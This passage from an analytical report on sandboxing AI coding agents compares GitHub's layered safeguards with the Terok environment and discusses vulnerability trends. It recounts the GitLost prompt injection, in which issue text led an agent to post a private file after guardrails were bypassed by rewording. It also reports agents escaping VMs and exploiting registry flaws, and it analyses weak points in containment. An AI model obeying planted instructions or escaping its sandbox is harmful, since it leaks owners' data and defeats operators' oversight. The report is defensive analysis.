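3. Other containers hold the secrets. A proxy adds the model provider's key to the agent's requests to the model. A gateway starts the connectors and keeps their credentials.
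4. A private network links the agent's container to a firewall, which allows traffic only to listed addresses.
5. The agent reads from GitHub through a read-only connector. If it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, a different connector stores the request without carrying it out.
6. After the agent has exited, fixed checks examine the stored requests. They reject kinds of change that the team didn't permit, limit the number of changes (to three pull requests per run, for example), and remove secrets and unwanted content such as web links.
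7. Only requests that pass all the checks go on to a later stage, which can apply them.

This removes several weaknesses that GitInject found in ordinary workflows. The agent can't read a token from the git configuration if GitHub keeps the token in another container. The agent also has little chance to see a rejection and try a different wording in the same run, because its changes are checked after it exits.

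GitHub logs activity at each boundary as well. The firewall records network destinations, the proxy records requests to the model, and the gateway records tool calls. If something goes wrong, staff can use these records, which are kept outside the agent's container, to reconstruct what the agent did.

The layers are less independent than OpenAI's. The agent's container, the firewall, the proxy and the gateway all run on one virtual machine, so they share a kernel and the Docker software that manages containers. A serious flaw in either could both expose the secrets and disable the firewall. GitHub's own runners use a new virtual machine for every run, so the agent couldn't stay on one for long, but a stolen key might still work after the machine is gone.

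### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that an agent in this system could publish the contents of a private repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Levi opened an issue in a public repository and wrote it to look like a routine request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, so no person had to look at it before the agent started. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, fetched a file from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request. The repositories were Noma's own, so the demonstration did not expose customer data.

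The safeguards that GitHub had described in March could all have worked correctly without preventing the leak:

| Safeguard | Why it would not stop the leak |
|---|---|
| The agent holds no credentials | The connector used its own credentials to read the private file |
| The firewall allows only listed addresses | The text left through GitHub itself |
| The team chooses which changes to permit | The team had permitted comments |
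| Checks remove secrets and links | The file could be ordinary text that is sensitive only because the repository is private |

This was another confused deputy, in which the connector used the organisation's authority to answer a stranger. The architecture prevented the agent from handing over its credentials, contacting a server of the attacker's choosing or changing the private code. But the workflow's configuration let anyone who could open an issue ask for the contents of private repositories. Restricting the agent to one repository would have prevented the leak without any change to GitHub's software.

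When a team writes such a configuration, the supplier that allows it shares responsibility for the consequences. The workflow had all three properties that should not be combined under Meta's Rule of Two: it read untrusted text, had access to private data and could communicate externally. GitHub's compiler processes the permissions and permitted outputs of every workflow, so it could in principle warn about this combination or reject it.

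GitHub had already announced in March that it planned more controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of whoever wrote the text. Such a control could block public comments once an agent had read anything private. It would work even if the model followed the planted instruction, because it would depend only on where the data came from and where it was going. But it would also block legitimate uses, such as using internal documentation to answer a customer's public question.

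Noma sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in calling the flaw critical. Its demonstration proves that the leak was possible but doesn't show how many organisations had given an agent this much access.

### Terok

In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) describe Terok, an open-source environment that applies similar ideas on a developer's own computer. They want to let a coding agent work unsupervised for long periods. They first thought a container would be enough, but soon added a firewall, a credential vault and a git gateway.

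The git gateway is a separate repository for each task. The agent can commit, branch and merge there freely, but it never sees the project's main repository. When the agent finishes, the developer reviews the result and decides what to forward. The vault keeps keys outside the container and inserts them into the agent's requests as they leave, much as GitHub's proxy does.

| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Terok |
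|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | A container on a pipeline runner | A container on the developer's machine, or experimentally a small virtual machine |
| Where credentials are | In a proxy and a gateway, each in its own container | In a vault outside the container |
| Network access | A list of permitted addresses | A list of permitted addresses, with a prompt to the developer about new ones |
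| Who checks the changes | Automatic checks after the agent exits | A person |
| What the designers trust | The virtual machine, Docker and the containers that hold the safeguards | The host, its kernel, the Podman container software and the safeguards outside the container |

Terok would make a leak like GitLost harder, because the agent's gateway contains only the project the developer chose. An instruction planted in that project could still make the agent send the project's contents to any permitted address that accepts them.

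A person can notice things that automatic checks miss, such as a change that makes no sense for the task. With Terok, developers review finished work instead of approving every command, which is meant to limit approval fatigue. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review is still a burden and that a covert backdoor would be hard to spot. They also cite a study of more than 33,000 pull requests written by agents as evidence that careful review takes more human effort as agents write more of the code. The firewall's prompts could bring back some of the approval fatigue, especially in a project that needs many outside sources.

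Vyskočil and colleagues state that they do not try to protect against an agent that escapes from the container or virtual machine, a host that is already compromised, or an untrustworthy model provider. Escape is the most serious of these exclusions for a capable agent, given that OpenAI's models escaped from hardened virtual machines during testing. Terok's default container shares its kernel with the host, where the vault and the firewall run, so one flaw in the kernel could defeat all four safeguards. The paper reports no attempts to break the design. Terok is therefore better suited to stopping careless or manipulated agents than to containing one skilled at finding flaws.

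### What the extra layers cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It had agents attack the new environment, which used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Few other companies could afford this, but separate firewall rules and an access token limited to one repository cost far less.

Much of the work is ongoing maintenance. Saved web pages go out of date, and each new batch brings outside material into the environment. Lists of permitted addresses need updating whenever a project adopts a new tool. Staff who fall behind will get complaints from people whose agents have stopped working, and the quickest way to resolve those complaints is to permit more than the task needs.

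GitHub faced a version of this problem when deciding what to put in the agent's container. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and many other tools. Installing them again inside the container would have duplicated work and forced GitHub to open the firewall to more addresses. Letting the agent read the runner's existing files avoids both problems, but someone then has to make sure the folders hidden from the agent include everything sensitive.

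Offline training may also be less realistic. OpenAI's models need practice at finding information and using websites, and without it they would be poorly prepared for their later work. Saved pages are good enough for reading and searching, but they are less useful for tasks in which a website has to respond, such as placing an order. WebArena, an independent research project that APPSO describes, runs working copies of an online shop, a forum and a software development site, so its tests can check, for example, whether an agent created a new repository. But someone has to build and maintain each copy, so a model can practise on far fewer sites than it will meet in use. Good behaviour offline is also weaker evidence of how a model will behave with a live connection.

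### New components that need trust

The added safeguards are themselves intermediaries. GitHub's proxy and gateway, like Terok's vault and git gateway, take input from an agent and act with authority that the agent lacks. If an operator adds another program to guard one of them, the operator must trust that program too. Adding more programs never removes the need for trust, because some program must hold the key or the network connection.

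An extra component can still be worth having if it is much simpler than the one it protects. A proxy that forwards requests to a single model provider and adds a key has far less room for bugs than a registry that handles a dozen package formats. An agent that took over such a proxy would get the key and a connection to the provider, a serious but limited loss. Terok's git gateway is less of an improvement because it has to process git data from the agent, which may expose it to flaws in git. Its main benefit is that a failure there happens before the agent's work reaches the main repository.

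A component's position matters as much as its size. A gateway placed behind the registry is one more program the agent must compromise to get out. But a gateway that has its own internet connection and that the sandbox can reach directly gives the agent another way out, because compromising that gateway alone is enough. An operator who adds a safeguard should therefore redraw the map of connections and recount the programs the agent must compromise on each route out.

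Storing many credentials in one vault or gateway keeps them away from the agent and makes them easier to replace, but a single flaw can expose them all. Operators can reduce this risk by running a separate vault for each task, or by storing only credentials that expire soon.

Removing an intermediary avoids the problem altogether, because nobody has to trust it anymore. For each intermediary, an operator can check whether the agent needs a live service or only a copy of what the service provides. For example, if an agent uses the same forty libraries every day, a folder containing those libraries could replace the registry.

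## How fast flaws are found and fixed

Operators who can't remove an intermediary have to judge how many flaws it still contains and whether they can fix those flaws before an agent finds them. The program's record in the CVE catalogue, the obvious place to look, is weak evidence about the future.

### What a CVE count measures

A CVE count partly measures how hard people have searched for flaws. PostgreSQL's clean record in 2025, which could have led an operator to choose it, partly reflected a lack of interest in searching it. About a year later, a single PostgreSQL release fixed 50 flaws, most of which had probably been there for years.

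CVE counts also rise for administrative reasons. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions that the organisations issuing CVE numbers have cleared backlogs, and that some open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. The CVE programme has also allowed more organisations to issue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data.

The overlap between separate searches is more informative than the count. Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and it also works for software flaws. Suppose two teams search the same registry independently. One finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the total is roughly

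n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 60. They have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain. With 12 in common, the estimated total is 25, and only about 2 remain. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy flaws, so the estimate is usually too low. JFrog's 35 fixes in less than five weeks are consistent with either many flaws remaining or only a few.

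### What current models can find

The best recent measurement comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak route that the testers had planted for models to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

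| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

No human helped the models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.

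The setup error makes the result less relevant to a company worried about outside attackers. The error matters less for containing an agent, because a sandboxed agent already starts next to internal services. The lack of a security team matters in both cases.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. An operator who tested a similar network with Sol in July could have concluded that the network was secure, but that conclusion would have been wrong by November.

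In other tests, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the "elite" tasks. The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

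### Discoveries and repairs in 2026

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In February, an association of security teams had forecast about 59,000 for the year, according to CSO Online (2026). Most of the increase came after August. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 in the first eight months, or about 240 a day, which implies more than 500 a day since then.

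VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a stable 1.4% of published flaws. Because the number of published flaws has grown so much, a stable share still means more exploited flaws. The share is also hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock doesn't calculate it, because the published total grows whenever more organisations start issuing CVE numbers. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws published in the last month.

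Even an accurate figure for the share of flaws exploited would be of little use for judging a particular agent. It reflects what attackers choose to exploit across all software, whereas a sandboxed agent can concentrate on the one program in its way. At OpenAI, agents exploited a registry flaw with a severity score of only 5.3.

Large software makers are fixing flaws at record rates. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. The company credits language models for the volume. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the Linux kernel project fixed over a thousand in the same month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

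Open-source projects with few staff have more trouble keeping up. Anthropic's models search open-source software for flaws, and the company publishes the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
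| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and most of the findings had not been reviewed. About 4% of the disclosed flaws had been fixed.

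The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches by the end of November, or about 12% of the disclosed flaws. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger also leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners find and fix in their own products. Still, most of the flaws that maintainers know about appear to be unfixed.

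Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in eight weeks. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, an unfixed flaw is less likely to stay secret than it used to be.

Checking reports also takes maintainers' time. Anthropic now offers a service that sends AI findings to maintainers without human review. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received this way. They confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

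### Exposure windows

An exposure window is the time during which an attacker can use a flaw on a particular machine. It ends when the operator installs a fix or blocks access to the faulty code. Public records don't show when most attackers first learned of a flaw, but they do give some useful intervals:

| Software | Starting point | Later event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git, CVE-2025-48384 | Published on 8 July 2025 | CISA listed it as exploited | 48 days |
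| Gitea, CVE-2026-60004 | Fixed on 27 July 2026 | CISA listed it as exploited | 29 days |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-82329 | Fixed on 28 August 2026 | CISA listed it as exploited | 5 days |
| OpenEMR, five flaws | Received CVE numbers on 8 November 2026 | Attackers used them against decoy servers | Within 1 day |
| Artifactory at OpenAI | OpenAI reported a flaw in July 2026 | Agents were using a different one | About 3 days |

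US federal agencies had to act on the git flaw, which can make a recursive clone run an attacker's code, by 69 days after it was published. A company that followed the same deadline could have let its agents clone strangers' projects with a vulnerable version of git for almost ten weeks.

CISA also lists exploited flaws late, and sometimes never lists them. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on OpenEMR, a medical records program, in 23 days. CISA had listed none of the flaws involved.

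These cases are too few to show a trend, but broader figures also suggest that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner. According to KIberblick, the median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. When researchers publish a working demonstration, attacks often follow within two days.

The OpenAI case is different because the agents' new flaw had no CVE and no fix, so installing updates faster would not have protected against it.

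A fix may also come too late if news of the flaw leaks. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* reports that researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation.

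Restricting access was a sensible response, and it is easier for someone running agents than for someone running a public website. An operator can disconnect the agents from an intermediary for a day, and the main drawback is delayed work.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time software makers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw. For reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic says it is making the change because other models are increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model can find. It will also wait only 30 days after a fix, instead of 45, before sharing full technical details. An operator who updates every three months could then be running software with published flaws.

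KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. That makes sense for most users, but an agent that already has access may be able to exploit some of these flaws before they are fixed.

In June 2026, CISA replaced its single deadline for fixing a flaw with one that depends on four questions: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. In the worst case, federal agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also check for a break-in. For the first question, an operator of agents should instead ask whether an agent can reach the system, because a package registry on an internal network would otherwise seem safer than it is.

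### Ways to find flaws first

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin used random input to crash between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tried. By 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

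Fuzzing works best for memory errors, which often cause a crash. A registry that makes a forbidden request doesn't crash, so a fuzzer misses the error unless someone has specified what the registry must never do. A fuzzer also checks only the code its tests reach. Git has had fuzz tests for years, yet several of the flaws it fixed in November 2026 were memory errors.

Independent auditors can find mistakes in permissions and design that don't cause crashes. X41's audit, for example, found critical flaws in git, whose code many developers had already read. But an audit covers only one version of the code. It can also leave behind problems of the same kind as those it found, as the integer errors in git's latest release show.

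Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program does what its specification says for every possible input. The enforcement premise in a containment argument needs this kind of evidence. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) gave such a proof for an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code were correct. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

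Such proofs hold up well in testing. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang and colleagues, 2011) reported errors in every compiler tested, but those in the partly verified CompCert were all outside the verified part. The method suits a connector that accepts three short values, or a proxy that adds a key to requests, but not yet a whole git server. AI may make proofs easier to produce, but someone still has to write the right specification. Nor would any proof about Artifactory's code have removed the shared credential at OpenAI.

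Operators can also have AI models attack a copy of their own intermediaries. OpenAI did this with its research environment and found escapes it could then close. At the median price of a successful Zero Energy run, a weekly test would cost about $8,700 a year, not counting the work of building the copy and fixing the flaws the model finds. But not everyone can get a suitable model. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI gives only approved security users access to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests.

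The tests can themselves be dangerous. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed credentials. The copy should therefore hold no real credentials and have no connection to any live system. AISI kept internet access off throughout its Zero Energy tests.

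### Whether defenders gain the most

Anthropic is optimistic that AI will help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives some support for this. It reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI has so far helped research more than attacks.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC disagrees. In the blog post that Martin describes, Chismon argues that attackers can easily tell whether an attack has worked, which suits automated tools, while defenders often have no clear sign of success. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, although Martin (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were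 new.

Chismon's argument applies more to installing fixes than to finding flaws. An operator who searches a copy of a registry gets the same clear signal as an attacker and can't break anything people depend on. The operator also decides when the agent first gets access, so the search can start before then.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a registry has one flaw. Each day the agent has a chance a of finding it, the operator has a chance d, and a repair takes r days once the operator has found it. If the agent never stops searching, the chance that it finds the flaw before the repair is

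1 − (d / (a + d)) × e^(−ar)

With a and d both at 1% and a repair time of 30 days, the chance is 63%:

| Change | Chance that the agent finds the flaw in time |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| The operator searches twice as fast | 51% |
| Repairs take 3 days instead of 30 | 51% |
| Both | 35% |
| The operator searches for 200 days and repairs whatever turns up before connecting the agent | 9% |

The head start helps far more than the other changes. But a real registry has more than one flaw, and the agent may need only one. Even after the head start, an agent facing ten such flaws has about a 59% chance of finding at least one in time. To lower that chance, the operator would have to search for longer or reduce how much code the agent can reach.

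The head start also shrinks whenever the software changes, because each new version contains code that nobody has searched for flaws. Testing every version before agents can use it would preserve the head start, but it could also delay an urgent fix for a flaw that is already public.
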